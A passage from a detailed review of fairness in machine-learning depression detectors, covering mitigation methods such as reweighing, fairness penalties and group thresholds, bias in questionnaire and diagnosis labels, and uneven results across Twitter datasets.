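If men's pitch averages 125 Hz with a standard deviation of 15, and women's averages 210 Hz with a standard deviation of 20, standardizing within each gender gives a man at 110 Hz and a woman at 190 Hz the same value, −1. The "disparate impact remover" matches the whole distribution, so that a woman at the 30th percentile of women gets the same value as a man at the 30th percentile of men. Both methods assume that the difference between the groups is unrelated to depression. In DAIC-WOZ, some of it might be related, because a larger share of the women are depressed. In that case, rescaling removes part of the signal that the detector needs.

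None of these methods guarantees a fair model. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) cites a proof that a model trained on unbiased data can still discriminate, because the learning algorithm can introduce its own bias.

### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps every person and every label, and changes how much each person counts. Kamiran and Calders give each cell the weight:

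weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people in the cell

The numerator is the share of the data the cell would have if gender and depression were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. For depressed women in DAIC-WOZ this is (63/142 × 43/142) / (24/142) = 0.79. The table shows the result next to sub-sampling.

| Cell | People | Weight | Weighted count | Left after sub-sampling |
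|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women | 24 | 0.79 | 19.1 | 19 |
| Healthy women | 39 | 1.13 | 43.9 | 19 |
| Depressed men | 19 | 1.26 | 23.9 | 19 |
| Healthy men | 60 | 0.92 | 55.1 | 19 |
| Total | 142 | | 142 | 76 |

After weighting, 19.1 of 63 women and 23.9 of 79 men count as depressed, so both groups have the same 30.3% rate as the whole set. The weights are close to 1, so little information is lost. The usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares) gives about 139 people for the weighted set, compared with 76 after sub-sampling.

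Kwok and colleagues build the weights into the training loss, the number that a network tries to make small:

loss = average over people of (weight × prediction error)

Some papers count reweighing as a method that acts during training, while others count it as a change to the data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, notes that reweighing helps only if the model can use weights. For learning algorithms that cannot, Kamiran and Calders resample each combination of group and label to its weighted count. In DAIC-WOZ, that means duplicating the records of five depressed men and five healthy women, and dropping those of five depressed women and five healthy men.

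Small samples limit reweighing. The same 19 men remain the only evidence of how depressed men sound, and each man's quirks now count 26% more. The weights also work by multiplying prediction errors, so they have little effect on a large network that fits all 142 people almost perfectly. If women really are depressed more often than men, a model trained on data weighted to equalize the rates will tend to understate women's risk and overstate men's.

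### Changing what the model learns to minimise

A developer can instead add the gap itself to the loss, so that the model pays for treating groups differently. Kwok and colleagues use:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × |TPR of men − TPR of women| + λ₂ × |FPR of men − FPR of women|

The developer has to tune the two λ values, which set how much fairness counts against accuracy. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so the formula replaces each group's true positive rate (TPR) with the average probability the model gives to the group's depressed members, and its false positive rate with the average for its healthy members. These averages can differ from the actual rates. If every depressed man scores 0.45, the formula gives men a TPR of 0.45, although a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model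 can't be calibrated and also equalise both averages across groups, so a strong penalty pushes it towards miscalibrated probabilities.

The program also estimates these rates from a small batch of data at each training step. A random batch of 16 of the 142 DAIC-WOZ participants has about a 9% chance of including no depressed men, in which case the denominator of the men's TPR is zero.

Worst-group loss drops the ordinary average altogether. Junias and colleagues compute the average prediction error for each group and train on the largest:

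loss = the highest of the groups' average errors

Each update aims to reduce the error of the group with the highest error. If the error is 0.9 for men and 0.6 for women, updates target only the men's error until the women's becomes higher. The method assumes that a group's error is high because training has neglected it. If the group instead has more wrong labels, the method trains the model to fit them.

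Their other training method keeps the ordinary error and adds a penalty on the widest gap between any two groups:

loss = prediction error + λ × largest difference between two groups' average errors

This penalty also shrinks when the better-served group gets worse.

Adversarial removal tries to strip information about gender from the model's internal representation of a recording. The developer trains two networks against each other. One, the adversary, learns to guess the speaker's gender from the representation. The other builds the representation and learns to detect depression while making the adversary fail:

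loss of the detector = error in predicting depression − λ × adversary's error in guessing gender

If the adversary predicts gender no better than chance, the representation holds no gender information that this adversary can find, although a stronger one might still find some. Removing all gender information also conflicts with detecting depression when depression rates differ by gender. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, women make up 44% of all participants but 56% of those with depression, so even a perfect detector's output would contain some information about gender. Developers can avoid this conflict by also giving the adversary the true depression label, so that only gender information beyond the label improves its predictions. Hu and colleagues object that adversarial training is often unstable and that it is hard to tell what it has removed. Their method, counterfactual inference, instead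 estimates gender's direct effect on the prediction and subtracts it.

### Changing decisions after training

Separate thresholds leave the model unchanged and set the probability at which it flags a person for each group. Kamiran and Calders explain that if a developer has only yes-or-no outputs and flips some at random, accuracy falls in proportion to the discrimination removed. With probability scores, the developer can flip the least certain cases first, so early corrections reduce accuracy only a little and later ones reduce it more. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) gives a stronger theoretical reason to use separate thresholds. For statistical parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap between groups within a set limit uses a threshold for each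 group. That result assumes the true probabilities are known, but a network trained on 142 people can only estimate them.

The developer has to set the thresholds from data, so with 19 depressed men in the training set, the scores of a few of them determine the men's threshold. If the developer sets it on the same people whose data trained the model, the scores will also look more certain than they will for new people.

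Reject-option classification changes only uncertain predictions. In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) choose a value θ between 0.5 and 1 and relabel everyone whose predicted probability lies between 1 − θ and θ. In that band, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable label and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. People outside the band keep their original prediction. If θ is 0.6 and "depressed" is the favourable label, this amounts to a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the other. These thresholds treat a missed case in the disadvantaged group as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because θ / (1 − θ) = 1.5, and a false alarm in the other group as 1.5 times as bad as a missed case.

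The rule assumes that biased decisions cluster near the borderline. A prejudiced recruiter, for example, might reject a borderline applicant but still hire an outstanding one. A depression detector may be uncertain for other reasons, such as a noisy recording. Networks trained on small datasets also tend to be overconfident, and the rule changes nothing if nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

The choice of which group to favour also matters. Kwok and colleagues favour the smaller gender group, which is women in two of their three EEG datasets. Women already had the higher base rate of depression in both, and in five of six tests on these datasets the method moved the ratio between the genders' flagging rates further from 1.

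### Who has to know a person's group

| Method | Group needed to build the detector | Group needed for each new person |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-sampling, Mixup, massaging, reweighing | Yes | No |
| Penalties, worst-group loss, adversarial removal | Yes | No |
| Deleting gender and the features linked to it | Yes, to find the linked features | No |
| Rescaling features by gender | Yes | Yes |
| Separate thresholds, reject option | Yes | Yes |

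The last column matters legally because a detector that uses a person's sex to choose its rule explicitly treats women and men differently. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to use the sensitive attribute only in training, and cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that, from December 2012, barred insurers from charging women less than men. Deleting the attribute may not be enough, because they read Australia's Sex Discrimination Act as also prohibiting indirect discrimination through characteristics that generally belong to one sex, which could include a voice feature. Neither example concerns diagnosis, and doctors routinely use different reference ranges for women and men in blood tests. Whether a separate threshold for depression is lawful will depend on the country and on who uses it, and a school or employer would find it harder to justify than a clinic would.

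Even methods that don't use group membership to make predictions need it in training, which can conflict with privacy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, health and ethnic origin are both special categories of data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds such as explicit consent. A developer who never collects ethnicity avoids that problem but cannot reweigh the training data by it or measure the gap between ethnic groups. Kamiran and colleagues argue that controlling discrimination is possible only when people's group membership is known. Inferring it is risky because, with classifiers as accurate as the ones Aguirre and colleagues used on tweets, nearly one user in five would get the wrong threshold.

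### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. The second is known as levelling down. Hu and colleagues' uncorrected model found five depressed women but two depressed men, and a developer could raise the women's threshold until it found two women as well. Equal opportunity would then hold exactly, but three more depressed women would go undetected and no man would be better off. Some healthy women would avoid a false alarm, but a developer could raise the threshold for that reason without aiming for fairness.

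Junias and colleagues' results by race show levelling down in practice. Before mitigation, their text model had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 for White participants, 0.71 for Black participants and 0.50 (chance) for Hispanic participants. The penalty on differences between groups made the model flag nearly everyone and brought all three scores to 0.57 or 0.58. The share of healthy White participants flagged rose from about 20% to 84%. The tuning rule probably contributed, because the choice of λ was based only on the smallest gap in TPR, without regard to false alarms.

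Worst-group loss did better, with scores of 0.65 for White, 0.72 for Black and 0.78 for Hispanic participants, although the score for White participants still fell by 0.10. The gain for Hispanic participants is based on three depressed people, compared with nine in the Black group and 21 in the White group.

The penalty can reward levelling down, which means making predictions worse for the best-served group. Raising that group's error by a small amount increases the ordinary part of the loss by that amount times the group's share of the data, but cuts the penalty by λ times the same amount. The total loss therefore falls whenever λ exceeds the group's share. Junias and colleagues searched λ values from 0.2 to 0.4, which don't reward levelling down between two genders of similar size but do when the best-served group is a minority that makes up 15% of the data.

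Some methods are designed to narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Calibrated equalised odds, for example, replaces a random part of that group's scores with the group's average. This keeps the scores calibrated but discards information about the people whose scores are replaced.

### A test on four large populations

The largest comparison in this field uses questionnaires and health records instead of text, speech or brain signals. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regression models and boosted ensembles of decision trees on four populations. They tested the models with ten-fold cross-validation, or five-fold for the UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. The table gives the results for logistic regression before mitigation.

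| Population | People | Depressed | Input variables | Balanced accuracy | TPR of women minus TPR of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN, young Americans at risk of maltreatment | 911 | 363 (39.8%) | 23 | 0.621 | 0.41 |
| FUUS, university students in Nice | 4,184 | 528 (12.6%) | 62 | 0.615 | not significant |
| NHANES, US national health survey | 36,259 | 3,168 (8.7%) | 86 | 0.719 | 0.17 |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 18,112 (3.9%) | 143 | 0.729 | 0.11 |

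Each dataset has similar numbers of women and men. Even if women were depressed twice as often, LONGSCAN would include about 120 depressed men and the Biobank about 6,000, compared with 19 in the DAIC-WOZ training data. In LONGSCAN, the depression label is based on the answer to a question at age 18, in NHANES on a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and in FUUS on a medical provider's assessment after a short screening. The Biobank models predict who will later develop depression, as recorded by hospitals or reported by participants.

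The models usually had a higher true positive rate (TPR) for the group with more depression. Women had a higher TPR than men in the three datasets where depression was more common among women. Among the Nice students, men and women had similar rates of depression, and their TPRs did not differ significantly. Low-income Americans had a TPR 25 points above that of high-income Americans, and foreign students had a higher TPR than French students. Dang and colleagues suggest that larger samples and more variables reduce the gap between the sexes, noting that sex was the most important input in LONGSCAN but ranked much lower in NHANES and the Biobank. However, the four datasets also differ in age, country and diagnosis, so comparing them cannot establish that size was the reason.

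They compared five mitigation methods: deleting the sensitive attribute, reweighing, the disparate impact remover, calibrated equalised odds and their own method of setting thresholds, called PSTA. The algorithm, printed in full in the 2022 preprint by Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Set every group's threshold to 0.5 and calculate the TPR for everyone in the training data.
2. For each disadvantaged group, try every threshold from 0 to 1.
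3. Keep the one that brings the group's TPR closest to the overall TPR.
4. Leave the other groups at 0.5.

This avoids levelling down because the better-served groups keep their threshold, but it does not aim for full equality because the target is the overall rate, not the best group's. In Hu and colleagues' test set the overall TPR is 7 out of 14, so the method would lower the men's threshold until the model found three or four of the seven depressed men. The model would still find five depressed women. The lower threshold would also produce more false alarms among men. The paper mistakenly attributes men's lower TPR and higher FPR under a single threshold to their lower scores, but lower scores would reduce both rates.

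Dang and colleagues ranked the methods in 32 scenarios, one for each combination of model, dataset and sensitive attribute, with a score that combines balanced accuracy (BA) and the gap in TPR:

score = 1.25 × BA × (1 − gap) / (0.25 × BA + 1 − gap)

The formula favours accuracy, so closing the 17-point gap between the sexes in NHANES would justify losing at most about 2.5 points of balanced accuracy. PSTA had the best score in 18 scenarios, reweighing in 12, and the disparate impact remover and calibrated equalised odds in one each. Deleting the attribute never had the best score. The comparison suits PSTA, which adjusts the quantity that the score measures, while reweighing aims to make group and label independent. Reweighing still came close, without needing to know people's groups when the model is used.

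Mitigation did not always succeed. Reweighing, the best method for income in NHANES, cut the gap in true positive rate from 25 percentage points to 9, but the remaining gap was still statistically significant. For sex in LONGSCAN, the smallest dataset, every method significantly reduced balanced accuracy. Correcting for one attribute also often widened the gap on another, especially when the developer just deleted a column.

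Dang and colleagues conclude that no single model gives equal outcomes across all depression-prediction problems, so developers have to test combinations of model and method on their own data. They would use PSTA in general practice, where they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. For specialist care they suggest reweighing or the disparate impact remover, which also lowered the false positive rate of the better-served group.

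## Studies of the labels

The measures and methods described so far assume the labels are correct, but most speech and interview datasets use questionnaire scores as labels, and these can be wrong. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* cites a meta-analysis that compared the PHQ-8 with semi-structured diagnostic interviews. A score of 10 or more identified 86% of the people diagnosed with major depression in the interviews, but also 14% of those without that diagnosis. If those error rates differ between groups, a detector can learn the difference and still pass every fairness test that uses these labels.

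Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men visit a clinic, and 100 of each are depressed. The questionnaire catches 86 of the depressed women. The men play down their symptoms, so it catches only 60 of them (a figure invented for the example). It also labels 126 healthy people of each sex as depressed. A detector then reproduces these labels without a single error:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 212 | 186 |
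| TPR, judged by the questionnaire | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FPR, judged by the questionnaire | 0 | 0 |
| TPR, judged by real illness | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Precision, judged by real illness | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The detector satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds perfectly, and men's flagging rate is 0.88 times women's, which is within the range usually accepted for statistical parity. Yet it misses 40 depressed men and 14 depressed women. A better model that recognised depression in the voices of 26 of the men whom the questionnaire missed would get a worse fairness score, because an auditor would count those men as false alarms. The men's false-positive rate would rise to 3% while the women's stayed at 0.

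### Do the questions work the same way in every group?

Psychologists check questionnaires for measurement invariance, which holds when equally depressed people tend to give the same answers whatever group they belong to. They fit a model in which one hidden quantity, depression, affects the answers to all the questions. Each question has a loading (how strongly the answers rise with depression) and thresholds (how depressed someone has to be before moving from "several days" to "more than half the days"). Researchers let these values differ between groups, then force them to be equal and see how much worse the model fits. Tests for differential item functioning check, one question at a time, whether equally depressed people in different groups tend to answer differently.

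In *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)*, researchers tested an adapted PHQ-8 in Madagascar across groups defined by sex, ethnicity, education and age. When they held thresholds and loadings equal across the groups, the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, changed by at most 0.007. A common rule of thumb accepts a drop of up to 0.01.

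Larger studies also found PHQ-9 scores comparable across groups. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* found this for six ethnic groups (Dutch, Ghanaian, Turkish, Moroccan, African Surinamese and South Asian Surinamese) among 23,182 people in the HELIUS study in the Netherlands. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found the same for sex, age and education among 30,449 people in Peru. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* cites a Brazilian study of 90,846 people with the same result for sex and age, and introduces a Quechua version that works alike for women and men, young and old. That last result covers only comparisons among Quechua speakers, so a score of 10 on the Quechua version could still mean something different from a score of 10 on the Spanish one.

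Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024) surveyed 1,012 English-speaking adults of mixed race or ethnicity in the United States for *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*. The questionnaire worked similarly for those with and without a White background. The question about thoughts of death or self-harm worked differently across generations, and younger people were more likely to report such thoughts. The DAIC-WOZ labels come from the PHQ-8, which leaves that question out, so this difference cannot affect them.

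The findings are less reassuring for patients who already have a high risk of depression. The Peruvian paper describes a Dutch study of such patients in primary care, in which sleep problems tracked depression more closely in women and loss of interest did so in men. The HELIUS researchers describe another Dutch comparison, in which the question about moving slowly or being restless worked differently for Surinamese and Dutch men. When they tested that question, people found it very difficult to answer because it asks about two opposite things, so they split it in two. Some of the agreement in their data may therefore come from using a clearer questionnaire than the standard one.

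Most people in a general-population sample have few symptoms, so they dominate any test of how well the model fits. But a detector's TPR depends only on people who are depressed, and the Dutch studies found differences among them.

A fit index also does not show how many people a difference would push across the cut-off of 10. *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale* gives some idea of how differences between questions add up, though it covers a different questionnaire, for older people. Four of that questionnaire's ten questions worked differently by sex. The largest difference was in the question about feeling like crying, which women endorsed more readily than equally depressed men. The whole scale still separated depressed from healthy people about as well in men as in women. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one,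 was 0.86 for men and 0.82 for women. Even with similar AUCs, the cut-off could affect men and women differently. If every woman scored one point more than an equally depressed man, both AUCs would stay the same but more women would cross the cut-off.

Invariance tests also cannot detect a group that under-reports every symptom, because the model estimates depression only from the answers. If men toned down all their answers to match those of someone less ill, the model would rate them as less depressed and the test would show no bias in the questions. Detecting this takes an outside check, such as a clinical interview. Studies cited in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) made that check for low-income Black mothers in US cities. These women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses,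 so the standard cut-off missed more of them, and some researchers recommend a lower one. *Computer adaptive testing strategies for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS)* gives one reason for the under-reporting, which is that mothers fear an honest answer will bring in child protective services, to which Black children are referred disproportionately often.

### Why women score higher

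Surveys regularly find about twice as much depression in women as in men. In the US health survey NHANES, 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 in 2013–2016 (Brody, Pratt and Hughes, 2018, *Prevalence of Depression Among Adults Aged 20 and Over*). In NESARC-III, a survey of 36,309 US adults interviewed using psychiatric criteria, men's odds of having had depression in the past year were half those of women (*Epidemiology of Adult DSM-5 Major Depressive Disorder and Its Specifiers*, 2018, as reported by Healio, 2018).

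Women may be labelled depressed more often than men because they are ill more often, whether for biological reasons or because they face more poverty, violence and unpaid care. Part of the gap may also come from measurement. Men may admit to fewer symptoms, or their depression may appear as anger or heavy drinking, which the PHQ does not ask about. The agreement between NHANES and NESARC-III does not show which explanation is right, because questionnaires and interviews both depend on what people are willing to report. The choice of symptoms could also contribute to the gap. The Peruvian paper cites studies in which women had more sleep and appetite problems than men. Two of the PHQ-8's eight questions cover these problems, and they can supply 6 of the 10 points needed for a "depressed" label. If women sleep badly for reasons unrelated to depression, those points overstate their illness.

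Until the pandemic, a trained interviewer asked NHANES participants the PHQ-9 questions. From August 2021, participants answered them on a computer with recorded audio. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males then scored 10 or more, so the female-to-male ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6. This could be because men hide symptoms from an interviewer but admit them to a computer. However, the later figures include teenagers, and much else changed between the two surveys. The gap also varies with age in a way that neither explanation predicts on its own. Among 12- to 19-year-olds, 26.5% of girls and 12.2% of boys scored 10 or more. Among people aged 20 to 39, the figures were 19.0% of women and 14.3% of men, and the difference was not statistically significant.

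Labels that depend on treatment would widen the gap between females and males again. Brody and Hughes found that 43.0% of females with depression had received counselling or therapy in the past year, compared with 33.2% of males. If a dataset counted people as depressed only when they had both a high score and therapy, the base rates would be about 6.9% for females and 3.4% for males, and the ratio would return to about 2.

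### Conflicting surveys on race

US surveys disagree about whether depression is more common among White adults. In the 2013–2016 NHANES data, 9.2% of Black, 8.2% of Hispanic and 7.9% of White adults scored 10 or more, and Brody and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these three groups. Asian adults had a significantly lower rate, 3.1%. Aguirre and colleagues summarise this survey as finding no difference by race or ethnicity, which overlooks the lower rate among Asian adults.

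In NESARC-III, by contrast, White adults had the highest rate. Healio reports odds ratios for depression in the past year, relative to White adults, of 0.6 for Black adults (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.68), 0.6 for Asian and Pacific Islander adults and 0.7 for Hispanic adults. If 12% of White adults had been depressed in that year, an odds ratio of 0.6 would mean that about 7.6% of Black adults had been. With intervals this narrow, chance is unlikely to explain the conflict.

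NHANES measured symptoms over the past two weeks, while NESARC-III counted people who had met the criteria for a diagnosis at any time in the past year. Brody and colleagues note that people in treatment may no longer reach a score of 10. Since White Americans are more likely to receive treatment, a two-week questionnaire could miss more of the White adults who had been depressed earlier in the year. This would explain part of the conflict, but the published rates don't show how much.

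The gap between groups can also depend on the period asked about, even within a single survey. *Ethnic Variation in the Cross-sectional Association between Domains of Depressive Symptoms* reports that 19.2% of White and 10.3% of Black participants had had major depression at some point in their lives. In the past year, 7.9% and 6.7% had had a depressive episode, with overlapping confidence intervals. Lifetime figures depend on people remembering an episode and describing it to an interviewer as an illness, and groups may differ in how often they do so.

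A developer who wants a representative dataset has to choose which survey to match. An auditor who requires statistical parity between Black and White people is implicitly accepting the NHANES estimates. White users are over-represented in Aguirre and colleagues' tweets by either survey's measure. Aguirre and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Amir and colleagues, who ran depression classifiers on social media and estimated higher rates among Black and Hispanic people than among White people. That study cannot settle the disagreement between the surveys, because any bias in a classifier's training labels carries over to its estimates.

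### Who gets a diagnosis

Some detectors learn from medical records, where a person counts as depressed only if a clinician diagnosed them and entered a code. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest test of the resulting bias. It used insurance records of 573,634 women and girls in Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. They included 314,903 White and 217,899 Black patients. After adjustment for other risk factors, White women had 2.06 times the odds of Black women of having postpartum depression recorded, and 1.37 times the odds of using mental health services.

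The models learned this pattern. A logistic regression flagged Black women at 0.31 times the rate of White women, and its true positive rate was 19 percentage points lower for Black women. The table shows the effects of the two remedies. The reweighing figures for service use come from *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review of such studies.

| Model predicts | Remedy | Flagging rate, Black to White | TPR of Black minus TPR of White women |
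|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | None | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| | Removing race | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| | Reweighing | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Use of mental health services | None | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| | Removing race | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| | Reweighing | 0.85 | −0.02 |

Reweighing worked better than removing race for both outcomes, and the groups are large enough to make this result much more reliable than any from DAIC-WOZ. But Park and colleagues calculated the true positive rate only among women with a recorded diagnosis. A depressed Black woman whose doctor never diagnosed her is counted as healthy, so the 0.02 does not include her.

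Many mothers with symptoms probably have no recorded diagnosis. *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders* (Hall, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) linked a survey of new mothers in Michigan to their Medicaid records. The sample was the 1,216 respondents who had reported symptoms, weighted to represent about 60,000 women who gave birth between 2016 and 2020. A clinician had recorded a mood or anxiety disorder for 44.5% of the White women and 27.2% of the Black women. The odds ratio of 2.15 is close to the one Park and colleagues found among all mothers, which suggests that much of the gap they found reflects differences in diagnosis instead of illness. The gap in Michigan did not narrow during the study, although by 2016 US professional bodies had recommended screening every mother.

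Hall and colleagues conclude that the gap cannot reflect a difference in illness, since all the women reported symptoms. That is a little too strong, because two screening questions produce some false positives, and the number could differ between the groups. They also cite a study of 2020 births in seven US jurisdictions, which found no racial difference in diagnosis. Its researchers asked the women whether a health professional had diagnosed them, and Hall and colleagues suspect that some said yes because they recognised the illness in themselves.

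More screening does not necessarily produce fairer records. Ryckman, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, examined 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana hospital system, 11,102 of them to women with a recorded depression diagnosis. Black women had 1.23 times the odds of being screened that White women had, but 0.60 times the odds of being diagnosed. The figures for Asian women, also compared with White women, were 1.31 and 0.16. Women whose main language was not English had 1.31 times the odds of screening and 0.36 times the odds of diagnosis of English speakers. Unlike Hall and colleagues, they did not restrict the comparison to women with symptoms, so lower rates of illness may explain some of the differences in diagnosis, particularly for Asian women.

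The choice of label can change which groups look most depressed. *Prenatal Depression and Symptom Severity by Maternal Race and Ethnicity* covered 258,452 pregnant people in California. Puerto Rican participants had the highest rate of diagnosed depression (26.7%), but Black participants had the highest rate of moderate to severe symptoms (17.3%). Black participants were only 3% more likely than White participants to have a diagnosis.

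Wong and colleagues trained models to predict questionnaire results instead of diagnoses, using the records of 19,430 mothers at a Los Angeles hospital, including 10,942 non-Hispanic White, 2,371 Asian or Pacific Islander, 1,842 Hispanic White and 1,402 Black women. The hospital used a broad definition of a positive result, which required at least 5 points on the PHQ-9, at least 8 on a questionnaire designed for new mothers, or any sign of suicidal thoughts. Women from minority groups had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of a positive result compared with non-Hispanic White women, and the racial pattern in the predictions was the reverse of the pattern with diagnoses. The models flagged minority women 24 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White women, and the share of women with positive results whom they missed was 18 points lower among minority women.

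Reweighing then shrank both differences to about 2 points. In the Medicaid data it had given extra weight to Black women with a diagnosis. In Los Angeles the same formula gave extra weight to White women with a positive screen, because fewer of them screened positive than would be expected if screening results were unrelated to race. Wong and colleagues warn that this may restore the bias against minority patients. An odds ratio of 1.5 in the labels means a gap of at most about 10 percentage points, so the unweighted models appear to have exaggerated the difference and would have sent many minority women for unnecessary assessments. The models were also weak, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64.

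### Four sources of labels

| Source | Who counts as depressed | Whom it tends to miss | Whom it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Anyone who reaches the cut-off | People who play down symptoms, including some low-income Black mothers and perhaps men | People with symptoms from another cause, such as poor sleep |
| Clinical interview of every participant | People who meet the criteria in the clinician's judgement | People who hide symptoms, or whose symptoms the clinician misreads | Fewer people, if the interview is structured |
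| Health record | People who sought care and received a diagnosis code | Black, Hispanic and Asian women, people who do not speak the local language, people without insurance | People with an old or provisional diagnosis |
| Public self-disclosure | People who post that they have a diagnosis | Everyone the health record misses, and everyone who keeps the illness private | People who are joking or claim a diagnosis they do not have |

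Interviewing every participant is the best of the four labeling methods because access to care does not affect who gets a label. It is also expensive, which is why the German trial described earlier had 128 depressed participants while the Medicaid study had more than half a million women. Participants' answers can still differ by group if they do not trust the interviewer. Hall and colleagues describe a stereotype of the strong Black woman that may lead patients to avoid disclosing symptoms.

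Wong and colleagues prefer questionnaires to health records because questionnaires provide a score for everyone who answers, so researchers can lower the cut-off for a group that under-reports its symptoms. When a diagnosis is missing from health records, there is no score to adjust. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a team that faced this problem while developing a postpartum depression model for hospital use. The team thought that the rate of depression in its hospital's records probably measured treatment rather than illness, which means that weights calculated from those records would equalise rates of treatment.

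Labels based on public self-disclosure depend on people's willingness to post about a diagnosis as well as on their receiving one. To build the smaller Twitter collection that Aguirre and colleagues studied, researchers searched for phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with", and a team that included clinicians checked that the matches were genuine. The check removes jokes and false claims, but the label still depends on access to a doctor. If depressed Twitter users received diagnoses at the rates Hall and colleagues found among Michigan mothers, and were equally willing to post about them, a depressed White user would be 1.6 times as likely to enter the dataset as a depressed Black user. Any difference in willingness to post would change that ratio. Both of the collections that Aguirre and colleagues examined also contained more women than the surveys would predict, as one would expect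 if depressed men are less likely to seek help or to write about it.

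## Studies of social-media text

A depression detector trained on public self-disclosures learns from people who were willing to write about their illness. Aguirre and colleagues studied how well such detectors work for users of different genders and races, which they say no earlier study had measured.

### Opposite results from two Twitter collections

Researchers trained models on two collections of tweets, CLPsych (950 users) and MULTITASK (2,800 users, including some of those in CLPsych). Half the users in each had disclosed a depression diagnosis. Each model was a logistic regression using four kinds of features: the words a user favoured, the average meaning of those words expressed as 200 numbers, the mix of 50 topics in the tweets, and word counts from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories such as anger or anxiety. The researchers repeated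 the training 100 times on random samples of users and averaged the F1 scores. They combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group because the collections contained so few users of colour.

They also rebuilt the MULTITASK data to test whether better demographic balance would help. Two versions matched the groups' shares to US depression surveys, and a third gave every group an equal share.

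| Group | CLPsych | MULTITASK, all data | MULTITASK, matched to surveys | MULTITASK, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.48 |

The model did far worse for women of colour than for anyone else on CLPsych, but on MULTITASK it did best for them and far worse for men of colour. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that depression classifiers perform worse on people of colour in general, but these results support only the narrower claim that one group of people of colour got much worse results in each collection. A developer who had seen only one collection would have guessed the wrong group in the other. If the cause were a stable difference in how women of colour write about depression, the model should have done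 poorly for them in both collections.

F1 may also exaggerate the gaps, because it depends on the base rate. A detector with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.80 in a group where half the people are labelled depressed. With the same error rates, its F1 is 0.44 where one person in ten is labelled depressed and 0.88 where nine in ten are. The controls in CLPsych were matched to the depressed users by age and gender but not by race, so the base rate could differ substantially between White users and users of colour. The paper's tables do not give the number of depressed users behind each group's score, so readers cannot work out from them how much of the difference between 0.41 and 0.91 is due to base rates.

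Differences in base rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Aguirre and colleagues also report gaps in error rates, which do not depend on the base rate. For equal opportunity, the average gap between pairs of groups was 0.25 on CLPsych and 0.18 on MULTITASK. It is somewhat unclear what they calculated, because they describe equal opportunity as equalising false positive rates, not true positive rates.

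The inferred demographics are another source of uncertainty. The race and gender classifiers both used the words in the tweets, and each was right a little over 80% of the time. To reduce errors, the researchers kept only users whose most likely group had a probability above 0.95. This favours users whose vocabulary is typical of their group, so the results may not hold for a Black user who tweets much like the White users in the data. Using the same tweets to guess someone's race and to detect their depression could also create links between the two.

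To check for this, the team tried two alternatives to the 0.95 filter. They split each user's tweets into two sets, one for inferring demographics and one for detecting depression, and for 622 CLPsych users they inferred demographics from names instead. Users of colour generally had lower scores under all three approaches. The gaps were widest with the 0.95 filter, which the team used for its main results because it needed the least computation. With name-based labels, Black users and men were over-represented and White users and women under-represented, the reverse of the pattern with tweet-based labels. The shortage of Hispanic users was the only imbalance that appeared every time.

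### More data and better balance

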